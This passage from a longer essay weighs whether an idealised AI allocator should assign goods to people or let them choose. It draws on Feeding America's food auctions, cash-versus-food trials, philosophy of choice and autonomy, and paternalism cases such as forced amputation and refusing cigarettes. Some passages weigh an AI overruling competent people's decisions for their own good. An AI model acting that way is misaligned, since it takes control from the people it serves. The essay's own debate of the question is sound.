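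But Doyal and Gough use "autonomy" to mean the mental competence to deliberate and choose, which is narrower than directing one's own life. To meet that need, an allocator would have to educate people, treat illnesses that impair their judgement and avoid dulling their minds, but it would not obviously have to let them order their own dinner. The woman in Pałka's planned day, who works on inventive problems when she feels creative, seems competent to deliberate even though she decides almost nothing about how she lives. Full assignment could pass Doyal and Gough's test unless people lose this competence by not using it. If they do, the allocator has a reason to leave them enough decisions to stay in practice, though decisions about hobbies might suffice.

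Critics who favor the capabilities approach object that distribution by need treats people as passive recipients. Needs theorists reply that a planner can offer people the means to meet their needs and let them decide whether to accept. Braybrooke, and Doyal and Gough, also want people in need to help decide what counts as a need, which answers the charge that officials would impose their own list. Participation gives less protection to people with unusual priorities, since the scholars could still lose a town vote on libraries and gyms.

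There are also needs for which choice adds nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if a village has only a polluted well, there is no reason to keep it open once clean water arrives just to give the villagers a choice. Still, the contrast between needs and choice is partly false, because people need the competence to choose. But we can't tell from this need which decisions people should make for themselves.

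### How Feeding America replaced its queue

Feeding America, a large US charity, has tried distributing food both by assessed need and by choice. It collects surplus food from manufacturers and shops and passes it on to about 200 regional food banks. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes how the charity changed its distribution system in 2005. Prendergast was one of the economists who designed the new system.

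Under the old system, food banks waited in a queue. Their positions depended on how much food they had received relative to a measure of need called the Goal Factor, which was roughly the number of poor people in their area. When a truckload became available, Feeding America offered it to the food bank at the front, which had four to six hours to accept or refuse it. A refusal counted against it as if it had accepted. As the system's designers intended, a food bank with a Goal Factor 1% higher received about 1% more food.

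Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of what the food banks received, and it knew little about the rest. It offered potatoes to the food bank in Idaho, which already had a warehouse full of them. The Goal Factor measured need by counting poor people. It didn't account for what those people already had, even though some food banks had generous local donors and others had almost none.

The replacement uses an artificial currency called shares. Each food bank receives shares in proportion to its Goal Factor and bids for truckloads in sealed auctions held twice a day. Every night, Feeding America redistributes the spent shares, again by Goal Factor. Small food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly, and a food bank can earn shares by taking a load that nobody wants. Shares can't be spent outside the system, so a food bank that is good at raising money gains no advantage. John Arnold,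 a food bank director on the design committee, opposed the market at the start of the process, telling Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." He later became one of the market's keenest users.

Food banks bid as much for one pound of cereal as for 49 pounds of fresh produce. They already had plenty of produce from other donors, and more of it might have rotted, so the low bids don't show that poor families have little use for vegetables. Giving food banks a choice also helped to reveal which of them needed the food. A quarter of them took less than half as many pounds as before, and another quarter took twice as many. Those that bought mainly cheap food, which Prendergast treats as the ones short of supplies, ended up with 66% more of the cheap food and 10% more of the expensive food than they would have had under the old system. This was possible partly because better-supplied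 food banks left some of their shares unspent.

Prendergast's later study, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), estimates that the change raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Food donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds. The auctions are still running, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

In *Choice by Design*, Altmann tries to find out which parts of the new system produced the gain. He used bids from 26,617 auctions between 2014 and 2017 to estimate how much each food bank wanted different kinds of food, then simulated the old system and several alternatives. He finds that the gain from the auctions was equivalent to a 32.7% increase in the supply of food. About 16% of the gain came from offering every load to every food bank, 36% from letting food banks show how much they wanted a load,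 and 48% from auctioning the day's loads together instead of one after another. The last two estimates have wide ranges, but they still suggest that much of the benefit came from letting food banks see everything on offer before they chose. He did not simulate a system in which food banks see the whole day's food but only rank it, so we don't know how much of the gain requires a currency.

One of his simulations resembles full assignment. Feeding America sends out food at random, in proportion to the Goal Factor, and food banks may refuse a load only if they already have an extraordinary amount of that type of food. In 99.5% of the runs, every food bank would have been better off without Feeding America. Food banks have to collect and store what they receive, so an unwanted truckload harms them more than an unwanted salmon harms a household. The simulated planner also makes no attempt to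 match food to food banks. Even so, the simulation shows how valuable a right of refusal is when a planner knows little.

### Food boxes, vouchers and cash

In the Feeding America case, organisations choose on behalf of hungry people. Randomised trials in Mexico and Ecuador tested what happens when poor families choose for themselves. A common worry about giving people cash is that they will spend it on what they want and go without what they need.

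J-PAL, a network of poverty researchers, describes the Mexican trial in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*. The trial began in 2004 and randomly assigned 208 villages in the south to receive food, cash or neither. The food came in a monthly box of seven basic items, including rice, beans, powdered milk and vegetable oil, plus a few extras such as tinned fish.

Cunha (2014), in *Testing Paternalism*, found that the box did not distort how much food families ate in total, because it held less than they would have eaten anyway. If a family eats 10 kilos of rice a month and receives six, it buys four and spends the savings on something else, just as it could have spent the price of six kilos in cash. The result varied for individual foods, since a family that never buys tinned fish saves nothing when it receives some. Cunha found small differences in nutrition between the two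 kinds of aid. The comparison is slightly uneven because the food was worth 33% more than the cash at local prices, as Hidrobo and colleagues point out.

The trial also showed that the form of aid can affect prices. Trucking in food adds to the local supply, whereas cash adds only to demand. In J-PAL's *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers in Mexico*, the difference in prices came entirely from remote villages, where shops face less competition. An allocator that controlled production could make more food when people received more tokens, but it could not enlarge the bay, so extra tokens for everyone would only raise the price of going there.

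The Ecuadorian trial compared cash, vouchers and food. In 2011 the World Food Programme gave Colombian refugees and poor Ecuadorians aid worth $40 a month for six months. Researchers randomly assigned neighbourhoods and smaller areas within them to one of the three kinds of aid or to none. The vouchers bought items from a list of nutritious foods at local supermarkets. The food parcel contained 24 kilos of rice, eight kilos of lentils, four litres of oil and eight tins of sardines. The researchers surveyed 2,357 households before the programme and 2,122 of them again afterwards.

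Hidrobo and colleagues found that all three kinds of aid improved the quantity and quality of what people ate. The food parcel increased calories the most, and vouchers increased variety the most. Vouchers were usually the most cost-effective. The parcel was the least cost-effective way to improve any outcome, because food cost so much more to deliver.

Families reported spending 83% of the cash on food, saving 8%, and spending about 6% on other purchases. Unlike the man who would rather have a monument, they used most of the money to meet a basic need. But they all had to attend monthly nutrition classes to receive the aid, so people given cash without instruction might spend it differently. Families that received the parcel ate 63% of it and kept most of the rest for later.

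The results also show that a need for good nutrition is too vague to guide an allocator. The parcel helps most when people are short of calories, but the vouchers are better when people eat enough and lack vitamins. Results also varied in the earlier trials that Hidrobo and colleagues review. Food raised total spending on food by less than cash did in Sri Lanka, while coupons and cash had similar effects in the Democratic Republic of Congo. This evidence gives some reason to trust poor families with choices, but little reason to think that one form of aid always meets needs best.

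### What better information would change

An AI allocator would know far more than Feeding America did. Prendergast thinks that, with the information available under the old system, offering everyone the same food was probably close to the best a planner could do. The auctions therefore beat a planner that didn't know what each food bank had in stock. Altmann attributes 93% of the otherwise unexplained variation in bids to changes in those stocks. A system that could check every shelf would have known about Idaho's potatoes without asking anyone to bid. The 93% may overstate how much such a system could learn from stock levels, because Altmann didn't observe them directly. His model treats changes in demand over time as changes in stock, but some may have been changes in what people wanted to eat.

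We can also learn little about such a system from the trials in Mexico and Ecuador, since every family that got food received a more or less standard package. An allocator could send lentils to one household and fish to its neighbour. Robots might deliver the food cheaply too, which would remove the main disadvantage of food parcels in Ecuador. The trials' main results concern what people ate, not whether families given cash were more satisfied with their lives.

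The Feeding America system also worked under favourable conditions. Prendergast stresses that a food bank that loses an auction can wait, because more than a million pounds of food arrive every day. A family that needs insulin cannot wait, so even if tokens suit most goods, an allocator would still have reason to provide urgent necessities directly.

An allocator could have data on the scholars' blood pressure and on how much longer they would live with the exercise equipment, and could establish that they would choose the library anyway. It would still need an instruction about whether their own priorities should prevail. If those priorities should prevail, and the allocator predicts the scholars' choice correctly, it can build the extension without consulting them. A theorist who cares only about satisfying preferences would have no complaint, but the scholars might object to not being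 consulted.

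## Why choosing matters when the outcome is the same

Suppose the allocator sends salmon to the woman in Pałka's planned day, and she would have ordered the salmon if it had sent her a menu. Suppose it is just as accurate about her clothes, her flat, her holidays and the people it seats next to her at lunch. The evidence on digital twins gives little reason to expect such accuracy, but assuming it sets aside the many complaints about planners that are really about bad guesses. If her life is still missing something when she has everything she would have chosen, it must have to do with choosing itself.

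"What she would have chosen" is ambiguous, though. It could mean what she would order tonight, after ten years of ordering nothing, or what she would order if she had been choosing her own dinners all along. People find out what they like partly by choosing, so the first answer might be salmon and the second curry. Pałka says that whether a plan that mirrors a person's own choices is authoritarian depends on how much room people have to shape their preferences themselves. To keep the case simple, we can assume that the allocator has not manufactured any of her wants and that she would order salmon either way.

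### Three reasons to want a choice

Scanlon, who devised the case of the man and the monument, explained why people want choices in his lectures *The Significance of Choice* (1988) and restated the account in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013). He describes three kinds of reason for wanting a choice and allows that there may be others.

One reason is instrumental, since a diner who orders for himself is more likely to get food he enjoys. How much this is worth depends on how well he chooses and who else could choose for him. Scanlon admits that in an exotic restaurant he might eat better if his more sophisticated friends ordered for him. The allocator never makes a mistake, so this reason disappears. Anyone who values choice only because it gets people what they want should have no complaint about the salmon.

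Choosing also matters because choices can express something about the person who makes them. Scanlon first called this value "demonstrative" and later "representational". He wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would like the present better if she chose it. He also wants to furnish his own apartment and write his own lectures, even if a decorator or a talented graduate student would do it better. He feels this more strongly about large decisions, such as which career to follow and how to live.

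Choosing has this value even when the allocator predicts the choice perfectly. The allocator might correctly predict that a man would pick the blue scarf for his wife, and deliver it to her on the right morning. She would have the same scarf, but she couldn't take it as a sign of how much thought he had given her. The outcome is not really the same in such cases, because he wanted to give her a scarf he had chosen, and nobody else can supply that. Choosing a plain dinner to eat alone expresses much less, so the woman loses little of this value when the salmon arrives.

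Expressive value can also be negative. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard makes a mother decide which of her children will live. Scanlon thinks it would have been better for her if the guard had chosen, because nobody could then have taken the result as a sign that she loved one child more. In a much milder case, a father with two children and one concert ticket might be glad if the allocator tossed the coin.

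Scanlon's last reason is symbolic. When members of a group normally decide something for themselves, a member who isn't allowed to decide it seems to fall below the group's standard. Teenagers may feel humiliated if their mothers insist on choosing their clothes, however good the clothes are. According to *The concise argument*, an editorial in the Journal of Medical Ethics, Tom Walker applies this idea to healthcare. A patient who would leave a decision to her doctor might still mind not being offered the choice.

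Symbolic value is less certain to survive, because it depends on what other people are allowed to do. Under full assignment nobody orders dinner, so the woman has no reason to think the planner has singled her out as incompetent. She might take the arrangement as a judgement on human beings in general. Few people feel insulted that calculators are better at long division, but they are still free to do it by hand. The insult would be clearer if the planner let most people refuse their dinners but took that right away from those it considered poor choosers.

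An allocator this well informed could also tailor choices to each person, which ordinary institutions cannot do. Scanlon observes that when we design institutions, we don't know how much each person values each choice, so we rely on rough assumptions, such as that it matters a great deal to choose what one wears. The allocator would know that Ann loves choosing furniture and that Ben hates it, so it could let Ann choose her own sofa and pick one for Ben. An allocator that took all three of Scanlon's reasons seriously would often leave people to choose, even though it knew what they would pick.

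### Fasting, starving and staying at home

Sen points out that a person who fasts, unlike one who starves, could have eaten. This suggests a different explanation of what the woman lacks. Sen distinguishes the culmination outcome, which is how things end up, from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes how they came about and what the alternatives were.

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen imagines a man who decides to stay at home one Sunday. In another version of the story, thugs order him to stay there and threaten to punish him if he leaves. He spends the day where he wanted to be in both versions, so he can't complain that the thugs frustrated his plans, yet Sen thinks it obvious that they have reduced his freedom.

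The allocator makes no threats, but the fasting case still applies to it. Suppose it correctly predicts that a religious man will fast on Friday, and so sends him no food. He eats as little as he intended, but he isn't fasting, because he has no food to give up. Some activities partly consist of turning down an alternative, so a planner that removes the alternative makes the activity impossible, however accurately it predicts the person's choices.

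Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, uses the case of Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher, to separate three ways a choice can go wrong. Her society might have removed engineering from her options because it thinks the job unsuitable for women, which Foster calls agenda manipulation. People in her village might have pressed her to adopt the wishes of a local chieftain (preference manipulation), or an official might have chosen for her (choice manipulation). Foster argues that even if Jill would have become a teacher anyway, these flaws in the process may change how we evaluate the result.

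Full assignment, even with perfect prediction, is like the official deciding for Jill. But Jill's case is disturbing partly because her career depended on luck and other people's whims, and the official could easily have made her a clerk. An allocator that reliably tracked what she wanted would not be deciding on a whim. Without the bad luck, the sexism and the risk of error, the only remaining objection is that the decision wasn't hers. That objection seems serious for a career but minor for a dinner.

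### Raz's three conditions

Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous person is partly the author of her own life, which is why it might matter that she makes her own decisions. He thinks autonomy requires the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation.

Two of Raz's examples show what he means by adequate options. A man who has fallen into a pit and cannot climb out has enough food to survive, but his only choices are trivial ones, such as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so she spends all her strength and thought on choices on which her life depends. Raz thinks neither is autonomous, because people need a mixture of large and small decisions and the chance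 to develop different sides of themselves.

Full assignment is much better than the pit. The allocator decides what the woman receives, but she decides what to say to her date and whether to fall in love with him. She also keeps the mental abilities, at least if she goes on using them. But she cannot take up painting unless the allocator sends paints, or move to another town unless it assigns her a flat there. Even if a perfect predictor sent the paints on the day she would have asked for them, she would still lack the option of doing something other than what it predicts. So full assignment fails the second condition over a large part of life. It need not fail the third, because the allocator could assign everything without threatening people or shaping their wants.

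Assignment with override can meet all three conditions, but only if the woman knows what she could ask for and the allocator provides it without penalising her, for example by sending worse dinners. Even then, Raz distinguishes having the conditions for autonomy from leading an autonomous life, which he contrasts with drifting through life and never using the ability to choose. Someone who accepted every default for fifty years would have the conditions for autonomy but would not be leading an autonomous life. The woman could leave her meals to the planner and still be the author of her life if she decided for herself where to live and what to work at.

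Raz also concedes that people need autonomy to flourish only in societies like ours, where marriages and careers take their meaning partly from being chosen. This helps the allocator's defenders, because a society that had relied on an allocator for three generations might have developed ways of life that need much less choice. A critic who follows Raz would then have to show that these ways of life are worse, and couldn't assume it just because we would find them unbearable.

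### What she would have agreed to

A defender of full assignment might say that the woman has in effect consented to the salmon, since she would have said yes. Ronald Dworkin gave the standard answer in 1973, when he wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody may make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed on Monday.

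In Dworkin's example, what he knows changes, but the problem remains even when the prediction is perfect. Suppose the allocator knows that Ann would give her brother a kidney if he asked. If a surgical robot took the kidney while she slept, she could rightly call it an assault, even though the prediction was correct. The fact that she would have consented doesn't give anyone permission to take the kidney, because permission comes from the act of consenting.

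But nobody needs permission to cook for someone. A friend who turns up with the curry you were about to order has done nothing wrong. The lack of actual consent therefore matters most where the allocator would need permission, such as to operate on Ann or search her flat. For dinner, the objection has to be that she can't refuse the salmon or get anything else, not that she never agreed to its delivery.

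Predictions about what someone would want are more useful when nobody can ask her. If a patient is unconscious, her relatives try to decide as she would have. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents that help people plan their future medical care, notes that policy requires these proxies to be faithful to the patient's wishes. But they often reinterpret or override those wishes under stress or in a conflict. A perfectly accurate allocator would serve such a patient better than many families do, but its predictions are less useful for the woman waiting for her dinner, because it could ask her.

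### Choosing not to choose

People can also decide to leave their decisions to someone else. When Scanlon asks his friends to order for him, nobody thinks he has given up control of his life. The woman Pałka describes tried choosing, found it tiring and stopped. If she willingly delegated her decisions, a defender of the allocator can say that the planned day results from her own choice.

This reply is convincing for assignment with override. Scanlon argues that people are often responsible for an outcome because they had a choice, even if they never made one. In his example, a closing gym warns its members to collect their things by 1 April. He means to fetch his tennis racquet, but forgets and loses it. He never decided to give it up, but he can't complain, because the gym gave him a fair chance to keep it. Similarly, a woman who could have sent back the salmon but didn't think to has little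 to complain about.

How fair the chance must be depends on what is at stake. Scanlon imagines clicking "Agree" on unread software terms and then wondering whether he has signed over half his income to Bill Gates. He thinks a click would not be enough, since a person has no reason to expect such terms there, and that very serious commitments may require explicit and deliberate agreement. A lifetime of decisions about homes, friends and medical care matters at least as much as half an income, so a society could hardly treat one click at eighteen as permission to make them all.

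People may also come to delegate so much through a series of small decisions. Pałka retells a story from the judge Guido Calabresi about New Haven, which a century ago had the second-highest concentration of eighteenth-century houses in the United States. None of the houses was worth keeping by itself, so people demolished them one at a time, and three are left. It may be just as sensible to let an AI choose breakfast, then clothes, then friends, although nobody would have agreed to hand over all of these choices at once. Pałka compares these decisions to those of a dieter who knows that chocolate cake will set him back but eats it because he is tired. Someone who delegates because she is tired has made a choice, but it is weak evidence of how she wants to live.

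The reply is a much weaker defence of full assignment, which gives the woman no way to change her mind. Suppose that after five years she wants to order her own dinners again. If the allocator delivers whatever she would choose, it must now give her a menu, and that is no longer full assignment. So perfect prediction and full assignment are compatible only while nobody wants to choose for themselves.

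### Counting the options on a menu

An override gives the woman options that she may never use. Economists have tried to say how much freedom such unused options provide. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start from three axioms for comparing menus:

1. If two menus have one option each, they offer the same freedom, because neither offers any choice.
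2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Together, these three harmless-sounding axioms imply that one menu offers more freedom than another exactly when it has more options. By the first axiom, salmon alone and beef alone offer equal freedom. By the third, they remain equal when an omelette is added to both, so "salmon or omelette" equals "beef or omelette". Repeating this step shows that all menus of the same size are equal. By the second axiom, two options offer more freedom than one. Adding the same new option to both menus then shows that three offer more than two, and so on.

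Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this the "naive principle of simply counting". Compare three menus for a woman who likes salmon best, then beef, then omelette, and dislikes everything else:

| Where she eats | What she can have | Number of options | Best option for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under full assignment | Salmon | 1 | Salmon |
| Under assignment with override | Salmon, beef or omelette | 3 | Salmon |
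| In a bad canteen | Cold porridge, stale bread, raw turnip or boiled cabbage | 4 | Cold porridge |

If we only count options, she is freest in the canteen. Foster traces this result mainly to the first axiom, which requires us to ignore how good the options are. He shows that if we keep that axiom and weaken the other two, we must still either count options, perhaps only up to some limit, or treat all menus as equal.

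One defense of the first axiom is that freedom differs from getting good things, so a person with only one option has no freedom, however good that option is. By that axiom, a train alone and a blue bus alone offer equal freedom. But if we add a red bus to both, the third axiom requires "train or red bus" to offer the same freedom as "blue bus or red bus", though the second is hardly a choice. An allocator that followed the counting rule could increase everyone's measured freedom by offering toothbrushes in 500 shades of blue.

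Economists have traditionally judged a menu by its best option instead. Full assignment and assignment with override then tie, because both give her salmon and the unused options don't count. Foster describes a compromise by Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu that compares the best options first and uses the number of options to break ties. This ranks the override first, full assignment second and the canteen last, which seems right for these menus, but adding toothbrushes to a menu could still break a tie. Under a more cautious rule, one menu beats another only if it does at least as well on both best option and number of options, and better on one of them. The override still beats full assignment, but the canteen has no definite place in the ranking.

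Foster also considers people who don't yet know what they will want. If Jill is torn between teaching and engineering, keeping both open is valuable because she may turn out to prefer either. This explains the value of unused options without counting them, and it gives ordinary planners a good reason to offer alternatives. But an allocator that could predict her preferences perfectly could wait and give her the right career when the time came. Its reason for offering alternatives would have to be that having them matters in itself, as it does for the man who fasts.

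### What people give up to keep control

Experiments can show whether people value deciding for themselves even when it doesn't improve the result. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) used a two-stage game. In the first stage, a player could keep control of a project or hand it to a partner, and she stated the minimum effort she would require from the partner before handing over control. Because more effort made success more likely, her answer identified two gambles that she treated as equally good, one with control and one without. In the second stage, the experimenters offered her the same gambles as plain lotteries, with nothing to decide, and measured how much cash each was worth to her.

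On average, players wanted the gamble without control to be worth 16.7% more before they would give up the decision. In another experiment published that year, David Owens and colleagues let people bet either on their own answers to a quiz or on a partner's. People gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control of the result.

These results suggest that many people place some value on control in itself but will also trade it. Someone with the average premium in the first experiment would let the allocator choose if the allocator's choices were a third better than her own. The experiments also involved single decisions and a human partner. People may resent depending on a partner who has his own interests more than depending on a machine that has none. And we can't infer from the price of one decision what people would want in return for all of them, just as we can't infer the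 value of the old town in New Haven from the value of one old house.

### Whether choice is a burden

Pałka's woman stops choosing partly because it tires her. In the best-known study of this problem, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a jam-tasting table in a Californian grocery shop. Of the shoppers who stopped at the table, 3% later bought a jar when it held 24 jams, compared with 30% when it held six.

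Later work found that this result is far from typical. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found that the average effect of larger menus was almost zero, although results varied widely. In 2015 Alexander Chernev and colleagues analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants to find out when the problem arises. Large menus were more likely to cause trouble when the options were hard to compare, the decision was difficult, or people were unsure what they wanted. It also mattered whether people had to choose something or were only browsing.

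People who had not ordered a meal for years would probably be unsure what they wanted. A planned life could therefore make choosing more tiring, and that tiredness would then look like evidence for the plan. Choice overload is a reason to offer fewer options, but it doesn't justify removing the right to refuse. People who can override the plan still have a default, so when they are tired they can do nothing and eat the planned meal.

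### Handing decisions to AI systems

Two studies from 2026 looked at how much people want to leave to AI. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, such as booking travel or giving support in emotional distress, and each person judged nine of them, one from each area of life. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than physical health, mental health and professional matters.

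People wanted more automation if they trusted the system more or expected to save money, and less if they worried that it would make the activity less fulfilling. This fits Scanlon's distinction between choosing as a means to a good result and choosing because the activity or its result should be one's own. In their written answers, people often wanted an AI system to do most of a task while they kept oversight or the final say. But they were judging imagined tools that might make mistakes. Someone who wants the final say over a medical decision may only want to catch errors, which a perfect allocator wouldn't make.

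Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared which kind of AI help people preferred with how well they did. They had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips with private values and tried to gain by trading them over nine turns. In one game, an AI Advisor suggested offers that the player could change or ignore. In another, a Coach commented on the player's own offers. In a third, a Delegate could trade on the player's behalf. All three used the same language model, which was better at the game than people. Players could decline the help on any turn.

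The Advisor was the favourite of 44% of players and the Delegate of only 19%, but groups gained significantly more in total only when they had access to the Delegate. The AI system's offers created more value than human offers in every version, but players with an Advisor or a Coach often altered or rejected them. Players who did not use the Delegate still gained 21.6% more when others used it, because better offers were available.

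The Advisor resembles assignment with override, and the Delegate resembles full assignment, except that players could always take back control. So the experiment suggests that an override can lose people money. The evidence is limited because Zhu and colleagues tested one stylised game, in which they fixed the value of every chip. Players could have no personal reason to prefer green chips, as a man might have for choosing his wife's scarf himself. Players who turned down a good trade just lost money, and they may not have realised it.

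The players' losses came from rejecting offers that were better than their own. In the perfect-prediction case, the allocator sends what the woman would have chosen, so she has no reason to send it back unless she resents not being asked. Except with scarce things such as the bay, letting her refuse would then do almost no harm. Full assignment has an advantage over the override only if the allocator sometimes gives people something other than what they would choose. Defenders of full assignment therefore have to argue that people sometimes choose badly enough for the allocator to overrule them, rather than rely on the accuracy of its predictions.

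## Paternalism and personal rights

Overruling people because they choose badly is paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, by Gerald Dworkin, treats these as separate conditions, and a planner can fail to meet a request without satisfying all of them. If the woman in the planned day asks for salmon and gets lentils because the salmon has run out, the planner isn't acting for her own good. If it withholds the salmon because she told it to keep her off rich food, it has her consent. It acts paternalistically if it has plenty of salmon but refuses her request, without her consent, because lentils are healthier.

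### Soft and hard paternalism

John Stuart Mill gave the standard example in 1859. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back only until she found out whether he knew about the damage. If he knew and still wanted to cross, even to kill himself, she would let him go. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him even then. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, states the soft view more generally, saying that interference is justifiable only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary.

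Philosophers also distinguish interfering with people's means from interfering with their ends. A weak paternalist would make someone wear a seatbelt if he cares more about safety than convenience but never buckles up. A strong paternalist would also make a motorcyclist wear a helmet when he prefers the wind in his hair to a longer life. An allocator's data would help much more with means than with ends. The allocator could calculate how much a helmet reduces the risk of death, but no amount of accident data could show that the motorcyclist is wrong to prefer the wind.

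Soft paternalism would give an allocator little reason to interfere, because if a man who speaks only Japanese were about to cross an unsafe bridge, it could warn him in Japanese. The allocator would need to hold people back only when information doesn't help, for instance because they are delirious or very young.

### Mill's two arguments

In an earlier essay, also titled *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin finds in Mill two arguments against interference. The utilitarian argument is that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, so officials who overrule them will usually do more harm than good. The other is that people are entitled to run their own lives, even badly. Dworkin points out that the utilitarian argument supports only a presumption against interference, not an absolute ban.

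The utilitarian argument against paternalism would fail if the allocator were accurate. Suppose that overruling 100 people about their diets would help 30 of them and harm the other 70, each by the same amount. Officials who can't tell the two groups apart should leave all 100 alone. An allocator that could identify the 30 would do more good by overruling only them.

A follower of Mill might answer that deciding for oneself is part of a good life. Mill wrote that a man's way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is best in itself. But then the woman's loss of control is just one more harm to weigh against the benefits of overruling her. If the lentils do her 10 points of good and overruling her does 3 points of harm, she is still 7 points better off.

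Only the claim that she is entitled to decide would rule this out, because that entitlement doesn't depend on how well she decides. Followers of Immanuel Kant defend a strict version of this claim. They think that taking even a foolish decision away from a competent adult treats her as a mere means to her own good. Cases make it easier to judge whether anyone has such an entitlement and how far it extends.

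### Refusing treatment

Suppose Ruth, who is 70, has a badly infected foot. The allocator correctly predicts that she will live ten more years if a robot surgeon amputates it and one month if not. She understands this and refuses, because she would rather die than live without the foot.

Under soft paternalism, the allocator could delay long enough to check that a fever or a bullying relative isn't behind her refusal, but would then have to leave her alone. If Mill's only argument were about knowledge, the allocator could operate anyway, since it has better information about her future than she does. Most people would think it seriously wrong to operate against her will, and English law lets an adult with the mental capacity to decide refuse even life-saving treatment. The case therefore supports the view that people are entitled to decide some things for themselves.

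A hard paternalist might reply that Ruth will be glad of the operation in a year, and the allocator might be able to predict this. But her gratitude would not show that the surgeon had permission. The operation may also change what she values. An allocator that can shape people's wants could even make her grateful, so her gratitude would be poor evidence that the allocator had done the right thing.

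The case is harder if Ruth refuses because she thinks the infection will clear up by itself, and still thinks so after the allocator shows her the evidence. A soft paternalist might say that her choice isn't voluntary because it rests on a mistake. But if the allocator is always right about the facts, this reasoning would let it overrule anyone who disputes them. To avoid this, a society would need a test of voluntary choice that people can pass while disagreeing with the allocator, such as whether Ruth can understand the evidence and reason about it, and some people who passed would die because they were mistaken.

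### Asking for something harmful

Suppose Joe asks for 20 cigarettes a day and understands the risks. Refusing him seems much less serious than operating on Ruth. If a friend won't buy Joe cigarettes, Joe can buy them himself, and nobody would say the friend has violated his rights.

But Joe has nowhere else to get cigarettes if the allocator controls all production. The definition of paternalism in *Internal and External Paternalism* includes limiting someone's liberty by omission, which fits the allocator's refusal well. The refusal has the effect of a ban, though no law forbids smoking and nobody punishes Joe for it. Today a government that wants to stop people smoking has to interfere with manufacturers, who can object. An allocator that runs every factory would only have to leave cigarettes out of its plans, and people born later might never learn that cigarettes had existed.

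Joe's right to decide how to live doesn't automatically oblige anyone to help him, just as the man who wants a monument to his god has no strong claim on other people's labour. But when robots can make cigarettes, helping Joe takes hardly anything from anyone else. If he smokes away from other people, the only remaining reason to refuse is his own good. Someone who thinks the allocator should respect Ruth's decision then has good reason to think it should respect Joe's.

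This reasoning has a limit. Suppose Joe asks for a drug that will permanently destroy his ability to make decisions. Mill thought a society should not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. By the same argument, an allocator could refuse the drug to protect Joe's autonomy rather than his health. The argument doesn't apply to cigarettes, which shorten smokers' lives but leave them able to make their own decisions.

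Under a guaranteed floor, the allocator could decline to make cigarettes without banning them, because Joe could still get tobacco from a neighbour who grows it. Under the other variants, he depends on what the allocator chooses to produce, so the allocator needs a stronger reason to refuse him.

Joe might also want the allocator to refuse. On Monday, when he is trying to quit smoking, he could ask it to send no cigarettes for a month, whatever he says later. Some philosophers justify seatbelt laws and short-term suicide prevention by arguing that everyone would agree to them if they thought clearly about their own weaknesses. Joe's request is better evidence than a guess about what he would agree to. The allocator would still need a rule for Friday, when he demands a cigarette. It could let him cancel the request with three days' notice, which is long enough for a craving to pass but leaves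 the final decision to him.

### Defaults and nudges

In 2003 Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a middle way called libertarian paternalism. It uses nudges, which are ways of presenting options that predictably change what people do without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives. For example, a cafeteria can put healthy food at eye level, and an employer can enrol new staff in a pension unless they opt out. Nudges are meant to help people achieve their own goals, so in theory they affect only how people pursue those goals.

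Assignment with override works through defaults of this kind. Thaler and Sunstein argue that some influence is inevitable, since the food has to go somewhere. Similarly, if the planner sends the woman anything before she asks, it has to choose what to send. But it could send the dinner she would have ordered, the dinner that is best for her, or a menu, and the inevitability of defaults is no reason to prefer the dinner that is best for her.

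One objection to nudges is that they often work without people noticing. When researchers hung a picture of a pair of eyes above an office coffee machine, workers paid for their coffee more often, though most of them either had not noticed the picture or had not connected it with paying. But nudges can still work when people are told about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when the researchers disclosed that they had chosen it because defaults are usually effective.

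Critics also object that many nudges exploit bad reasoning. Automatic enrolment works because people tend to stick with whatever they already have, and when this turns out well they have even less reason to change the habit. Others call nudging manipulation, but there is no agreed account of manipulation. In experiments that Fox and Tannenbaum reported in 2015, people on the left mostly approved of a nudge when the example served a liberal cause and opposed it when it served a conservative one, and people on the right did the reverse. They may therefore have been objecting to the nudges' goals rather than to nudging itself.

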